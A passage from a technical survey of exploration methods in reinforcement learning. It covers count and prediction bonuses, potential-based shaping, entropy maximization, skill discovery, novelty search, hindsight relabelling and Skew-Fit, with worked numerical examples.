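The 2019 paper concludes that bonuses improve performance on hard-exploration games and typically hurt it on easier ones. But the improvement on hard games comes almost entirely from *Montezuma's Revenge*. On the other six, the paper describes epsilon-greedy as competitive, and in *Gravitar* epsilon-greedy was clearly ahead. These games were labeled "hard" because an older, weaker agent failed at them. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, RND did no better than CTS pseudo-counts, although RND was newer and had a much higher published score.

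RND had a higher final score than epsilon-greedy in 25 of the 60 games, PixelCNN in 24, ICM in 22 and CTS in 18. NoisyNets scored higher than epsilon-greedy in 44, despite its modest score in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Many of the differences are small enough to be chance, but some are very large. RND scored 2,675 in *Chopper Command*, where epsilon-greedy scored 12,578. CTS scored zero in *Elevator Action*, where epsilon-greedy scored 75,946. In *Tennis*, however, both pseudo-count agents scored about 23 and epsilon-greedy scored about zero.

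Progress on *Montezuma's Revenge* was therefore a poor guide to progress elsewhere. The team retuned CTS and RND on five other games and got much the same results, so tuning on *Montezuma's Revenge* was not the whole explanation. When they extended some runs to a billion frames, scores on most of the hard games levelled off or fell, and only RND kept improving on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that Rainbow makes bonuses partly redundant. It can replay a rare, important transition many times, so the agent doesn't need a bonus to go back to it.

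The benchmark tested bonuses with only one learner, so it doesn't show that they are useless. It left out the Monte Carlo return, which Ostrovski and colleagues had found essential for pseudo-counts in the sparsest games. It also used RND's prediction error without the original paper's other techniques, some of which were critical to RND's score.

Later tests on simulated robots also gave mixed results. Whitney and colleagues added a count bonus to soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control that already encourages random actions. The bonus significantly hurt performance on two of four ordinary tasks and made little difference on the other two. When they made the same tasks harder to explore by restricting the starting positions and making the rewards sparse, the bonus helped on two and hurt on the other two.

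### One policy for exploring and one for the task

Whitney and colleagues' solution, called DEEP, trains two policies on the same data. The task policy learns only from the task's reward, so the bonus can't distort it. The exploration policy learns only from the bonus, which DEEP recalculates whenever it uses a stored transition. This policy can learn faster and less stably without disturbing the task policy.

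During training, the agent multiplies the probabilities that the task policy and the exploration policy give to each action, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. If the task policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the exploration policy gives them 0.2 and 0.8, the products are 0.14 and 0.24, so the agent takes the second action 63% of the time. During testing, it uses only the task policy.

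DEEP matched or beat plain SAC on all eight versions of the robot tasks, and learned much faster on the versions that were hard to explore. Another test used a hallway with a reward of up to 0.1 near the start and 1 at the far end. SAC stayed at the nearby reward, while DEEP found it and moved on to the larger one. Whitney and colleagues also tried learning separate value estimates for the task reward and the exploration bonus, but using one policy to maximize their sum. This never did better than an ordinary bonus, so the benefit seems to require separate policies.

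This approach requires training a second policy, with more updates per step than usual. The task policy also has to learn from actions it might not have chosen, which not every algorithm can do well. Thorough exploration can waste time too. When Whitney and colleagues placed a very small goal close to the start, SAC's random movements found it sooner than DEEP did. Their robot tasks used 6 to 24 numbers to describe each state, so the results don't show how well the method works with images.

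### Showing the agent its counts

Separating the policies protects the task policy, but the exploration policy still has to learn from a changing bonus. Creus Castanyer and colleagues address this with SOFE, which adds the visit counts to the agent's state. The same position with the same counts then always earns the same bonus, and the agent can learn that its next visit will earn less. For E3B, the episodic bonus that generalizes counts to features, SOFE adds the matrix C or its diagonal instead.

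One test of SOFE used a maze where reaching the only reward took 75 coordinated actions. Agents without a bonus never found it. Three of the learning algorithms came close to the best possible result, but only with SOFE. One of the three had a memory network that could in principle have learned to count on its own.

They also compared SOFE with DeRL, an earlier method that trains separate exploration and task policies. The test was DeepSea, a task that requires a longer sequence of correct moves as its size increases. These are the average returns when both methods used deep Q-learning:

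| DeepSea size | DeRL | SOFE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 14 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

SOFE did better at the three largest sizes with one of the three learning algorithms tested. With the other two, it averaged 0.13 or less at those sizes and often did worse than DeRL.

SOFE makes the set of states much larger because each state includes the visit counts. In a maze of 100 cells where each count runs from 0 to 10, there are 11¹⁰⁰ possible sets of counts for every position. The agent will see almost none of them, so its network has to generalize from the few it does see. SOFE also doesn't stop the bonus from outweighing the task, so an agent that can predict its bonuses may just get better at moving around the maze to collect them.

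### Bonuses that cancel out

*Potential-based shaping*, which dates from 1999, adds a reward that can't change which policy is best. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the agent receives an extra reward

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over an episode of N steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first and the last:

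$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t F_t = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the total bonus is −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does, so it can't make one policy better than another.

An exploration bonus usually depends on the agent's whole history, so it does not fit the standard form of potential-based reward shaping. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) converts it to a potential-based form with a method called PBIM. In the simplest version, the agent receives its bonuses as usual, and PBIM subtracts their total at the last step, adjusted for discounting. With γ = 0.9, bonuses of 1 and 0.5 in the first two steps require a penalty of 1/0.81 + 0.5/0.9 = 1.79 in the third and last step. Discounted to the first step, the bonuses total 1 + 0.45 = 1.45 and the penalty is 0.81 × 1.79 = 1.45, so they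 cancel.

PBIM kept agents from settling on a suboptimal policy in two small grid tasks, and it could speed up training. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, 2024) presents a more general method, GRM, which can take back each bonus after a fixed delay instead of at the end of the episode. An older method, PIES, reduces the weight of the bonus to zero before training ends.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that none of the three did better than plain RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*. PBIM's formula may be one reason. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, it offsets a bonus of 1 at the first step with a penalty of about 23,000 at the last. A more basic difficulty is that the guarantee concerns the policy that would be best after unlimited learning, but an agent that has not yet found the reward needs the bonus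 to influence what it does now.

Forbes and colleagues' newer method, ADOPS, removes only the part of a bonus that would change which action is best. It estimates the task return and the intrinsic return separately. Suppose the best action for the task has an expected task return of 1 and an intrinsic return of 0.3, for a total of 1.3. Another action has a task return of only 0.8 but earns a bonus of 0.5 now and 0.4 later, for a total of 1.7. ADOPS cuts the immediate bonus to just under 0.1, which brings the total just below 1.3. If the immediate bonus had been 0.05, the total would have been 1.25 and ADOPS would not have changed it. ADOPS can also raise the bonus of an action that is best for the task.

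Unlike PBIM, ADOPS lets the total intrinsic return depend on what the agent does, and it improved on plain RND in *Montezuma's Revenge*. But its ideal form uses the exact returns of the best policy for the task. A learning agent has only estimates of these returns, and they are least reliable early in training, when the agent most needs to explore.

### Adjusting the weight during training

An agent can change the bonus weight β as it learns instead of changing the bonus itself. Agent57 does this by choosing among policies with different values of β, but it has to train all of those policies.

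Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the weight for each state. Their method, ACWI, trains a small network to output β(s), and the agent learns from

$$r_t = r_t^{\mathrm{e}} + \alpha\,\beta(s_t)\,r_t^{\mathrm{i}}$$

The network learns to maximize the correlation between the weighted bonus and the task reward that follows. It therefore raises the weight in states where high bonuses tend to precede success and lowers it elsewhere. Nguyen and Nguyen tested ACWI with ICM's bonus on five MiniGrid tasks, against fixed weights from 0.1 to 2. The best fixed weight varied between tasks, but ACWI matched or beat the fixed weights on four of the five tasks without separate tuning.

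ACWI had no clear advantage on the fifth task, a large empty room where the agent almost never reached the goal early in training. When nearly every return is zero, the bonus has nothing to correlate with, so β(s) stays close to its starting value of 1. The method therefore helps least when reward is hardest to find. It may also lower the bonus on a route to a better reward that the agent has not yet discovered. The user still has to choose the overall scale α, which was 0.001 in these experiments.

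Changing the weight adds another source of change to the reward. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the established guarantees cover fixed shaping rewards, and describes the relationship between adaptation speed and learning stability as unresolved.

A schedule set before training avoids some of this uncertainty, but someone has to find a good one. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used four evolutionary algorithms to search for schedules that combined three extra rewards: a count bonus of 1/√N, a reward for any action that changed the agent's own state, and a reward for being close to the goal. The schedules they found consistently gave the count bonus the most weight early in training.

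On a task where the agent had to find a key and unlock a door, the average return was 0.67 with the task reward alone and 0.74 with the best schedule. On a second task, the average was 0.87 with the task reward alone and 0.90 with the best schedule, but the schedules from two of the four algorithms averaged 0.27 and failed completely in seven of ten runs. The search judged each schedule by a single training run, so it could easily pick one that had done well by chance. The gains also can't be credited to the count bonus alone, because the reward for being close to the goal gives the agent information it would lack in most exploration problems.

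The search also required a lot of training. Each algorithm could train up to 12 agents in each of 15 generations. One training run on the first task takes 2 million steps, so finding a single schedule for it could take up to 360 million steps.

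## Diversity as an objective: spreading visits evenly

Before an agent has a task, an exploration bonus has no task to compete with. The agent can then aim for *diversity* by visiting every part of its environment equally often, which prepares it for many possible tasks. Unlike novelty, which is a property of a single state, diversity is a property of a whole set of visits, goals or behaviours.

### Measuring an even spread

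The usual measure of diversity is *Shannon entropy*. If a share d(s) of the agent's visits goes to state s, the entropy is

$$H(d) = -\sum_s d(s)\,\ln d(s)$$

Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely and lowest when one is certain, as Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) explain in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats, and its maximum for n states is ln n. When d is the distribution of states a policy visits, its entropy H is the policy's *state-visitation entropy*.

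Suppose an environment has four areas, and the agent makes 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% of its visits to them. The last two columns give the square-root count bonus for comparison:

| Area | Share d | −ln d | Part of the entropy, −d ln d | 1/√N after 100 visits in all | 1/√N after 10,000 visits in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.306 | 0.13 | 0.013 |
| B | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.361 | 0.18 | 0.018 |
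| C | 0.09 | 2.41 | 0.217 | 0.33 | 0.033 |
| D | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.046 | 1.00 | 0.100 |

The entropy is 0.93 nats, compared with a maximum of ln 4 ≈ 1.39. An even spread over about two and a half areas would have the same entropy (e^0.93 ≈ 2.5).

Coverage, the share of states visited at least once, is a cruder measure. This agent has full coverage even though it almost never visits D. In *SUN*'s grid worlds, every method visited every state, but their entropies differed substantially.

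### From entropy to a series of bonuses

Entropy depends on all of the agent's visits, so the agent can't earn it as a reward for a single step. Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, solve this by using the gradient of the entropy, which gives the effect of a small increase in each state's share:

$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial d(s)} = -\ln d(s) - 1$$

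The −1 is the same for every state, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. What remains, −ln d(s), is a novelty bonus that is larger for rarer states. The method repeats four steps:

1. Estimate how often the current mixture of policies visits each state.
2. Reward each state by the gradient at that estimate.
3. Find a policy that is close to the best for this reward.
4. Add this policy to the mixture with a small weight η, and scale down the weights of the others.

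To use the mixture, the agent picks one policy at random according to the weights and follows it for the whole run.

In the four-area example, suppose the agent can go straight to any area and stay there. D has the highest bonus, so the first new policy stays in D. With η = 0.1, the shares become 0.54, 0.27, 0.081 and 0.109, and the entropy rises from 0.93 to 1.13. C now has the highest bonus, so the second policy goes there. The third returns to D, and the entropy reaches 1.30.

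If each new policy replaced the mixture, the agent would spend all its time in D and the entropy would be zero. The next reward would then send it somewhere else. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026) saw oscillations in methods that recompute −ln d after each policy, and had to blend successive rewards to stop the oscillations.

The agent also has to pick one policy at the start of each run and follow it to the end, instead of averaging the policies' actions at each step. Suppose one policy takes two steps left and another takes two steps right. Picking a policy at random for each run leaves half the runs at each end, while picking a direction at random for each step brings half the runs back to the middle. Only the first method averages the policies' state distributions, as the proof requires.

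Because −ln d is infinite for a state with no visits, Hazan and colleagues add a small constant inside the logarithm. They prove that the mixture comes within ε of the highest attainable entropy after a number of rounds proportional to |S|/ε², up to logarithmic factors, where |S| is the number of states. For four areas and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 790,000 rounds, although the example above got that close in three rounds.

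The proof assumes that the agent can find a nearly optimal policy for each reward, which is hard in an unknown environment. For small environments, Hazan and colleagues provide a planner that uses the same optimism as R-MAX, so the method still relies on visit counts to reach new states.

Their preliminary experiments used three simulated control tasks. The entropy rose from round to round, and the agent spread its visits more widely than one acting at random. They did not compare it with an agent using a count bonus. They also trained on a related measure of evenness, whose gradient is proportional to 1/d. With that gradient as the reward, D would be worth 60 times as much as A, compared with nine times under −ln d.

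### A target that does not fade

The table shows how this differs from a count bonus. If the agent keeps visiting the areas in the same proportions, every 1/√N bonus falls to a tenth of its value between 100 and 10,000 visits, while −ln d stays the same. Once the spread is even, every area has a bonus of 1.39 and the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. If the agent starts to neglect one area, that area's bonus rises, however many times the agent has visited it.

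This persistence is useful for collecting data before the agent has a task, but it can interfere with the task later. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds an entropy reward to the task reward. It found that discounting the entropy reward more steeply helped prevent too much exploration in environments where the episode continues after the agent completes the task.

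A perfectly even spread is often impossible. Suppose three side rooms open only onto a central hall, and the agent has to change rooms at every step. It then spends half its time in the hall, and the highest possible entropy is 1.24 instead of the 1.39 that an even spread would give. *SUN* observes more generally that rare states are rare because the agent has to cross common ones many times to reach them.

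Discounting also distorts the objective by giving later visits less weight. In Hazan and colleagues' formulation, with γ = 0.9, everything after the first 50 steps has only 0.5% of the total weight, so a room more than 50 steps away hardly counts. Adamczyk and colleagues use the long-run average instead. In a small grid world where stepping off a cliff sends the agent back to the start, their method came close to the maximum entropy. The policy was far from random, because the agent had to steer away from the cliff to keep exploring. The method needs a known or learned model of the environment's transitions, and so far it works only when those transitions are deterministic.

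When exact states never recur, researchers estimate density from distances. If a state's k-th nearest neighbour among the stored states is far away, the state is in a sparsely visited region. *State Entropy Maximization with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration* (2021) measures this distance between the outputs of a fixed, untrained network and uses ln(1 + distance) as the reward. A distance of 1 gives a reward of 0.69, and a distance of 0.1 gives 0.10.

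The full entropy estimate also includes the logarithm of the number of stored states, which the reward leaves out because it is the same for every state. Without this term, the reward shrinks much as a count bonus does, because the distances between states get smaller as the agent stores more similar ones.

### Skills that an observer can tell apart

An agent can also aim for diverse behaviours. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, train a set of *skills*, which are policies that share one network and differ only in a label z. Their method, DIAYN, picks a label at random at the start of each episode. A second network, the discriminator, guesses the label from each state the agent visits, and the agent's reward is

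$$r = \ln q(z \mid s) - \ln p(z)$$

where q is the probability the discriminator gives to the correct label and p is the probability of picking that label. With four equally likely skills, the reward is 0 if the discriminator has no idea (q = 0.25), 1.28 if q = 0.9, and 1.39 if it is certain and correct. Two skills therefore count as different if a single state is enough to tell them apart.

In terms of entropy, DIAYN maximizes the *mutual information* between states and skills:

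$$I(S;Z) = H(S) - H(S \mid Z)$$

H(S) is the entropy of the states that all the skills visit together, and H(S | Z) is the average entropy of the states that a single skill visits. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this objective favours visiting many states overall but few with each skill.

Maximizing the mutual information between skills and states does not guarantee broad coverage. If two skills each cover their own half of a 100-cell grid evenly, the mutual information is ln 100 − ln 50 = 0.69. If the skills stay in opposite corners, it is still ln 2 − 0 = 0.69, although the agent visits only two cells.

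DIAYN also rewards random actions, which makes it harder for a skill to stay in one place and pushes the skills further apart. Eysenbach and colleagues prove in their appendix that dividing a grid world evenly among the skills is one of the optima without the reward for randomness, and is close to optimal with it. This is weaker than their claim that the even division is the unique optimum.

DIAYN's simulated robots learned to run, hop and flip without any task reward. The four-legged robot learned many curved walks but no straight one. A controller that chose among these skills did better than standard algorithms at jumping hurdles and at visiting five waypoints in order. Performance on the waypoint task improved when the discriminator received only the robot's centre of mass, so that skills counted as different only if they moved the robot to different places.

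*METRA* (2023) reports that methods based on mutual information often settle on simple, static behaviours with limited coverage. Its own method rewards skills for travelling far, where distance is the number of steps between states. However, *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* (2025) points out that METRA gives no reward for a repetitive motion, because the reward depends on the difference between where a skill starts and where it ends.

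### Novelty search

*Novelty search* comes from evolutionary computation, where a program keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones by varying those with the highest scores. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, score each candidate by how different its behaviour is from earlier behaviours, and ignore how well it does at the task. The score is the average distance to the k nearest behaviours:

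$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

The neighbours μᵢ come from the current population and from an archive of behaviours that were highly novel when the program first found them.

In the maze experiments, the candidates were neural networks that controlled a robot. The behaviour was the robot's final position, and the distance between two behaviours was the squared distance between the final positions. A robot that finished 2 units from each of its nearest neighbours scored 4, and one that finished 10 units from each scored 100.

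Lehman and Stanley designed a hard maze with dead ends close to the goal. A search that rewarded finishing near the goal solved it in 3 of 40 runs, and a search that selected candidates at random solved it in 4. Novelty search solved it in 39. Novelty search and the goal-directed search both always solved an easier maze, but novelty search needed about a third as many trials. Both mazes were designed to be deceptive, so the results don't show that novelty search would do better when the distance to the goal is a good guide.

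The choice of behaviour measure also helped. A final position has only two coordinates, and one of the possible positions is the goal. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) notes that novelty search can perform poorly when the space of behaviours is vast or includes features unrelated to the task. *Agent Spaces* (2021) also argues that the subjective choice of what to measure compromises the method.

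Novelty search is related to maximum-entropy exploration. *BR-NS* (2021) cites work suggesting that, if the space of behaviours is bounded, the archive eventually becomes an even sample of it. But the two methods measure different things. In this maze, novelty search treats two robots as identical if they take different routes to the same corner. Their routes do affect state-visitation entropy, and DIAYN's discriminator can tell the robots apart along the way.

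### An even spread over the wrong things

Whether visits are evenly spread depends on how the designer divides the environment into states. Suppose a building has a hall with 990 positions and a control room with 10. Spreading visits evenly over positions gives the control room 1% of the agent's time, while spreading them evenly over rooms gives it half. If the agent never entered the control room and spread its visits evenly over the hall, the entropy over positions would be only 0.01 nats lower, even if the control room contained the only useful switch. Yuan notes that policies trained to maximize Shannon entropy may almost never visit some states, and describes Rényi entropy, a generalization of Shannon entropy, as a remedy.

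Noise causes a more lasting problem with this objective than with a count bonus. In a corridor with 100 states and a television with 50 channels, an agent that spreads its visits evenly spends a third of its time at the television forever. Adamczyk and colleagues acknowledge that maximizing entropy is poorly suited to such cases.

Even without noise, some actions take more tries to understand than others. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) therefore treats entropy as one of a family of objectives that also includes weighted averages and worst-case coverage.

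*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* gives an example with three states, a start state and two others labelled 0 and 1. The environment also contains a hidden bit. The action TEST takes the agent to the state whose label matches the bit, which reveals the bit. The action RANDOM takes the agent to state 0 or state 1 with equal probability. After either action, the agent stays in the state it reached forever.

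With γ = 0.9, the start gets 10% of the discounted visits whatever the agent does. If the agent always chooses TEST, the matching state gets the other 90%, and the entropy is 0.33 nats. If it always chooses RANDOM, the two other states get 45% each on average, and the entropy is 0.95. Choosing each action with equal probability gives 0.83. The ranking is the same for every discount factor between 0 and 1, so every entropy-maximizing policy chooses RANDOM, which gives the agent no information about the bit. By the paper's criterion of exploration, each of these policies is strictly worse than choosing TEST.

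With either action, each run visits the start and one other state, so RANDOM doesn't make any single run more varied. The extra entropy appears only in the average over many runs.

DIAYN does only slightly better in a similar example with two skills. One action reveals the bit, and two others lead to separate labelled states. The revealing action leads to the same state whichever skill takes it, so the discriminator can tell the skills apart perfectly only if at most one of them uses it. Every optimal pair of skills therefore reveals the bit in at most half of its runs, and some pairs never do.

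As in the alarm example, these results apply to a policy that gets a single run. Hazan and colleagues' algorithm restarts the environment many times during training, so it could still find the bit by trying TEST.

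## Choosing rarely achieved goals as a curriculum

A policy trained only to visit states evenly can't be directed to a particular state afterwards. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a reason to train agents to reach goals instead. A *goal-conditioned policy*, π(a | s, g), takes both the state s and a goal g as input, so a single network can learn to reach many different goals.

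A goal is usually a few numbers that the program can calculate from the state, such as the position of a box that a robot arm moves. Every state therefore achieves some goal, and the agent succeeds if this *achieved goal* is close enough to its target g. The usual reward is −1 for each step until the agent succeeds and 0 once it has, so an agent that never succeeds gets the same reward whatever it does.

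### Learning from missed targets

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, start from a hockey player who shoots at the net and misses to the right. The shot failed, but it shows how to score in a net standing further to the right. Their method, HER, applies this idea to the replay buffer. It stores each transition with the original goal, then stores it again with goals the agent achieved later in the same episode, and recalculates the reward. In the notation of *GCHR* (2025), the new goals for step t come from the set

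$$\mathcal{G}_t = \{\phi(s_{t'}) : t \le t' \le T\}$$

where φ(s) is the goal that state s achieves and T is the last step.

Suppose an agent in the twenty-cell corridor is told to reach the last cell but gets only as far as the sixth. Every step of this attempt earned −1, but if the goal is changed afterwards to the sixth cell, the attempt counts as a success and the agent can learn from it how to get there. This *hindsight relabelling* is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent chooses but not how the environment responds to them. It requires a learning method, such as Q-learning, that can use actions chosen in pursuit of a different goal.

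Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested HER on a row of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the agent has to turn a random starting pattern into a random target pattern. Deep Q-learning solved this for up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 with it. A count bonus would not help much, because 50 bits have about 10¹⁵ patterns, too many for any agent to visit a useful fraction. With relabelling, the agent doesn't need to have seen its target before, because the patterns it passes through are as random as the targets and the network can generalize from one to the other.

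They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck to a place beyond its reach, and lift a box into the air. They used DDPG, a relative of Q-learning for continuous actions, which failed at all three tasks without relabelling and solved them almost perfectly with relabelling. Adding a bonus of 1/√N instead of relabelling produced some progress on sliding and none on the other two tasks. Relabelling worked best with four or eight new goals per transition, all from later in the same episode. Drawing goals from the whole of training worked much worse. Relabelling also helped when the target was the same in every episode, although the agent learned faster when targets varied.

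### When the target is too far away

Relabelling teaches the agent about goals it has already reached and similar ones, but it doesn't take the agent to new goals. According to *Generalized Back-Stepping Experience Replay in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2024), if the target is distant, the chance of reaching it by random exploration falls exponentially, and the agent learns only from failures.

Andrychowicz and colleagues could not train any policy for the lifting task when every target was in the air, so they began half of the episodes with the box already in the gripper. They later found this unnecessary if some of the targets were on the table. In both cases, a person made the task easier by supplying intermediate steps.

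In *Maximum Entropy Gain Exploration for Long Horizon Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, Pitis, Chan and colleagues (2020) found that as the required lifting height increased, an agent using relabelling alone could no longer learn the task in a reasonable time. An agent told to lift a box to 40 cm when it has never lifted one has little basis for choosing its actions. The box mostly stays on the table, so relabelling produces more examples of reaching goals at table height.

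Pitis and colleagues conclude that the agent should ignore such targets at first and set its own goals. It therefore needs a way to choose those goals.

### Why rare goals form a curriculum

A toy example from the same paper has 101 goals in a row, numbered 0 to 100, and the agent begins with only goal 50 achieved. When the agent aims for a goal, it hits that goal 40% of the time, each goal one place away 20% of the time, and each goal two places away 10% of the time.

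Suppose the agent has achieved every goal from 40 to 60. If it aims for 60, it has a 30% chance of landing on 61 or 62, which are new. If it aims for 59, the chance of reaching a new goal is 10%. The chances are the same for 40 and 41 at the other end, and aiming anywhere from 42 to 58 can't produce a new goal. An agent that picks uniformly at random among its 21 achieved goals therefore discovers a new one in 3.8% of attempts. Once it has achieved 81 goals, this falls to 1% because more of them are too far from either end to lead to a new goal, although aiming for the lowest or highest goal still gives a 30% chance.

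Achieved goals are also rarest at the edge. When the agent first lands on 61, it has been there only once, so 61 becomes its next practice goal. Each attempt adds more visits to 61, and some overshoot to 62 or 63. Soon 61 is no longer rare, and a goal further out replaces it. The agent doesn't need a measure of difficulty or the direction of the target to do this.

In this example the agent's aim never improves. In a real task, practice at the frontier also provides the data the agent needs to reach it more reliably. Every successful route to a goal passes through that goal, so Pitis and colleagues expect that the more often an agent has achieved a goal, the more useful its experience is for learning that goal. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of reinforcement learning with skills and subgoals, adds that an agent pushed to the limit of its ability may learn new behaviour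 by combining goals it has already mastered.

The rarest achieved goal is not always at the edge. In simulations of the toy example, an agent that always aimed for its rarest goal sometimes spent dozens of attempts filling gaps in the interior. It still spread its achieved goals almost as fast as an agent given all the landing probabilities, and much faster than one that chose evenly among achieved goals.

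### Skew-Fit

Pong and colleagues derive their rule from the mutual information between states and goals:

$$I(S;G) = H(G) - H(G \mid S)$$

Skew-Fit maximizes the mutual information between goals and final states, H(G) − H(G | S). DIAYN maximizes the same quantity with skill labels in place of goals. H(G) is the entropy of the goals the agent sets itself. H(G | S) is the uncertainty about which goal the agent was pursuing, given the state where it ended up, and is zero if the agent always reaches its goal. Ordinary goal-conditioned training reduces H(G | S), so Skew-Fit has to increase H(G).

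The first term is highest when the goals are spread evenly over all valid states, but the agent doesn't know which states are valid. If goals are camera images, nearly every possible pixel arrangement is noise that no camera would record. The agent can only draw on states it has seen, and most of those are close to the start.

Let p(s) be the density of the states the agent reaches, and let q be a generative model, which can both produce goals and estimate how probable they are. To make q uniform, one would train it on samples from the uniform distribution U. With samples from p instead, each one needs a weight to correct for how often p produces it:

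$$\mathbb{E}_{U}[\ln q(s)] = \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{U(s)}{p(s)}\ln q(s)\right] \propto \mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\frac{1}{p(s)}\ln q(s)\right]$$

The last step holds because U is the same for every valid state. The density p is unknown too, so Skew-Fit estimates it with the model from the previous round, q_t, and softens the correction with an exponent:

$$w(s) = q_t(s)^{\alpha}, \qquad -1 \le \alpha < 0$$

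The correction ranges from none at α = 0 to complete at α = −1. Values in between reduce the effect of bad estimates. If the model estimates a state's probability as 0.0001 when it is really 0.01, the weight is a hundred times too large at α = −1 but only ten times too large at α = −0.5.

Each round has four steps:

1. Draw goals from the current model and try to reach them.
2. Weight the visited states by w.
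3. Draw a new sample of those states in proportion to their weights.
4. Fit the next model to that sample.

In the four-area example, the agent's visits had shares of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01. If the model's estimates are exact, a state with share p gets a new share proportional to p × p^α, or p^(1+α). With α = −0.5, this is the square root of p, so the shares become 0.45, 0.32, 0.17 and 0.06, and the entropy rises from 0.93 to 1.19 nats. If the agent reaches all its goals, the rarest area's share rises from 1% to 6%, 13%, 18% and 21% over four rounds, approaching 25%. With α = −1, it reaches 25% in one round.

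### When Skew-Fit converges

In this ideal case, where the model always matches the states the agent reaches, Pong and colleagues prove that the shares converge to a uniform distribution whenever −1 ≤ α < 0.

Real models are only approximate, but a second result shows that weighting still raises the entropy if the model's log density is positively correlated with the true log density over the states the agent reaches. Roughly, the model must identify which states are rare but need not estimate accurately how rare they are. The result guarantees an increase only for negative α close enough to zero, so α = −1 may be too strong. It also assumes unlimited samples.

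A third result shows that entropy converges to its maximum over repeated rounds if two conditions hold. Each round must raise the entropy unless the spread is already even, and the change from one round to the next must be continuous in a particular sense. This continuity requires any two distributions with equal entropy to lead to distributions with equal entropy in the next round, and the square-root rule above doesn't meet that requirement.

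The theory also requires that the policy have some chance of reaching every valid state, and that the states the agent reaches have at least as much entropy as the goals it sets. An agent early in training that ignores its goals and stays near the start violates the second assumption. The first holds even in the twenty-cell corridor, where random actions reach the end once in a million attempts, so the theory doesn't limit how long convergence takes.

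### Opening a door from pixels

The experiments therefore matter more than the proofs. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to reach different positions in a labyrinth, and only Skew-Fit made significant progress. Aubret and colleagues list its average final distance from the goal as about 1.5, compared with 7 or more for two other ways of choosing goals. An agent with a hash-based count bonus also failed, because the bonus outweighed the reward for reaching the goal.

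Pong and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that saw only images and had to open a door, push a puck or pick up a ball. The competing methods usually failed because their goals became less varied. In the ball task, the arm sometimes picked up the ball by accident. The rate of pickups hardly changed after the first 100,000 steps with most methods, but it rose with Skew-Fit because images of a lifted ball were rare and the agent kept choosing them as goals. The best α varied between tasks, but α = −1 always did better than no weighting.

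In the final experiment, a real robot arm learned to open a door without a task reward or any training goals chosen by a person. The agent compressed each camera image into a short code, and its reward was the negative distance between the codes for the current image and the goal image. Without Skew-Fit, the robot only began to open the door after five hours. With it, the robot opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost every time after five and a half, eventually reaching a success rate of 95%. The paper's introduction gives the training time as about five hours. This comparison used one training run per method, so the difference could partly be luck.

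### The minimum-density rule

Skew-Fit aims for an even spread of goals, whereas the maximum entropy goal achievement (MEGA) objective of Pitis and colleagues aims for an even spread of everything the agent has achieved since training began. They use the whole history because an agent that relabels its experience learns from all of it.

Let p(g) be the share of goal g among the n achieved goals in the buffer, and let η = 1/n. If the agent achieves some goal g′ once more, the part of the entropy change that depends on g′ is

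$$\Delta H(g') = p\ln p - (p+\eta)\ln(p+\eta), \qquad p = p(g')$$

Dividing by η and letting n grow gives −ln p − 1, the entropy gradient that Hazan and colleagues used as a reward. After 10,000 visits in the four-area example, one more visit to the least visited area raises the entropy by about 0.00037, while one more to the most visited area lowers it by 0.00004.

The agent chooses which goal ĝ to pursue, but not which goal g′ it actually achieves. If q(g′ | ĝ) is the probability of achieving g′ when it pursues ĝ, the best choice maximizes

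$$\sum_{g'} q(g'\mid\hat g)\,[-\ln p(g')] \;=\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) + H(q)$$

D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. The best goal therefore leads to outcomes that are unlike the agent's history and varied among themselves.

The agent has little data from which to estimate q for rare goals, and by the time it has enough, those goals are no longer rare. Pitis and colleagues therefore assume that the agent always achieves the goal it pursues. Then q is 1 for g′ = ĝ and 0 for everything else, H(q) is zero, and the sum reduces to −ln p(ĝ). The best goal is the one with the lowest density:

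$$\hat g^{*} = \arg\min_{\hat g}\; p(\hat g)$$

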